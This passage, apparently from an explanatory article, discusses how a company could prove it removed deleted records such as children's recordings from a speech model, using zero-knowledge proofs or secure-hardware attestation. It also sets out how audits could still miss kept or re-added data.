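The largest of these networks has about 50 parameters, while modern speech models have millions or more. Proving that a linear regression model had been retrained without 10 of the records took about five minutes, and proving that a record was absent took less than a second.

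Proving time grew in proportion to the amount of training data. At the rate for linear regression, proving one pass over 98 million recordings would take nearly three years on the same server, even if each recording had only 10 numbers. Eisenhofer and colleagues did not try to speed up the underlying proof system, and any faster system would speed up their protocol. They suggest proving the original training only once, or not at all if users trust it, since proving a removal can take as little as a fifth of the computation.

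*zkUnlearner* (2025), a later system of the same kind, adds defences against two published forging methods. But no one appears to have published a proof of removal for a model as large as those used in commercial chatbots.

### Secure hardware

Secure hardware can replace the mathematical proof with a signed statement. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area where the computer's owner can't interfere, then sign a statement of which program ran and what it produced. This is called attestation. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that a company could train its model and remove data from it in such an area, then send users the signed result. They describe another research group's system that retrains part of a model this way after each deletion request.

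The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the company. Eisenhofer and colleagues also mention that sealed areas have limited memory, that the graphics chips that train large models are difficult to include, and that attacks can extract secrets from side effects such as timing.

An attested training run would tie a dataset to a model much more firmly than a spot check. If the chip signed the hash of the full dataset, the company could not add 20,000 recordings to one part of the run without changing the hash. An auditor could then sample the dataset that matches the hash, as with replay, without repeating any of the training.

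### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof about listed records doesn't show that the list is complete. Any children's recordings that the company failed to identify would stay in the training data, and every proof would still be valid.

The proof can also miss copies of deleted data. Eisenhofer and colleagues give each record a unique identifier, so two users who submit the same data have different records. A company could delete a child's recording and add it again under a new user's identifier, and it would count as a new record in the proof. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem open because an honest user might have submitted the same data.

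A company could also pass the audit with a retrained model and keep answering its customers with the old one. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and point to methods for proving which model produced a given answer. Secure hardware could also prove this by signing each answer together with the hash of the model that produced it.

An auditor who keeps copies of the old and new models can run a simpler check. The auditor searches for recordings that the two models transcribe differently, then plays them to the smart speaker as an ordinary customer would. If 3,000 such recordings, chosen at random, all get the new model's answer, the 3/n bound implies that at most 0.1% of such requests still go to the old model. The check works only if the company can't recognise the auditor's account, and the auditor has to repeat it whenever the company updates the model. A filter or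 a small numerical difference could also change some answers.

Even if every customer gets the new model, the company could keep the old one for internal work or use it to generate training data for the next model. An auditor could search the company's servers for files whose hashes match the old checkpoints. But a copy saved in a different number format would have a different hash, so the auditor would have to compare the parameters themselves.
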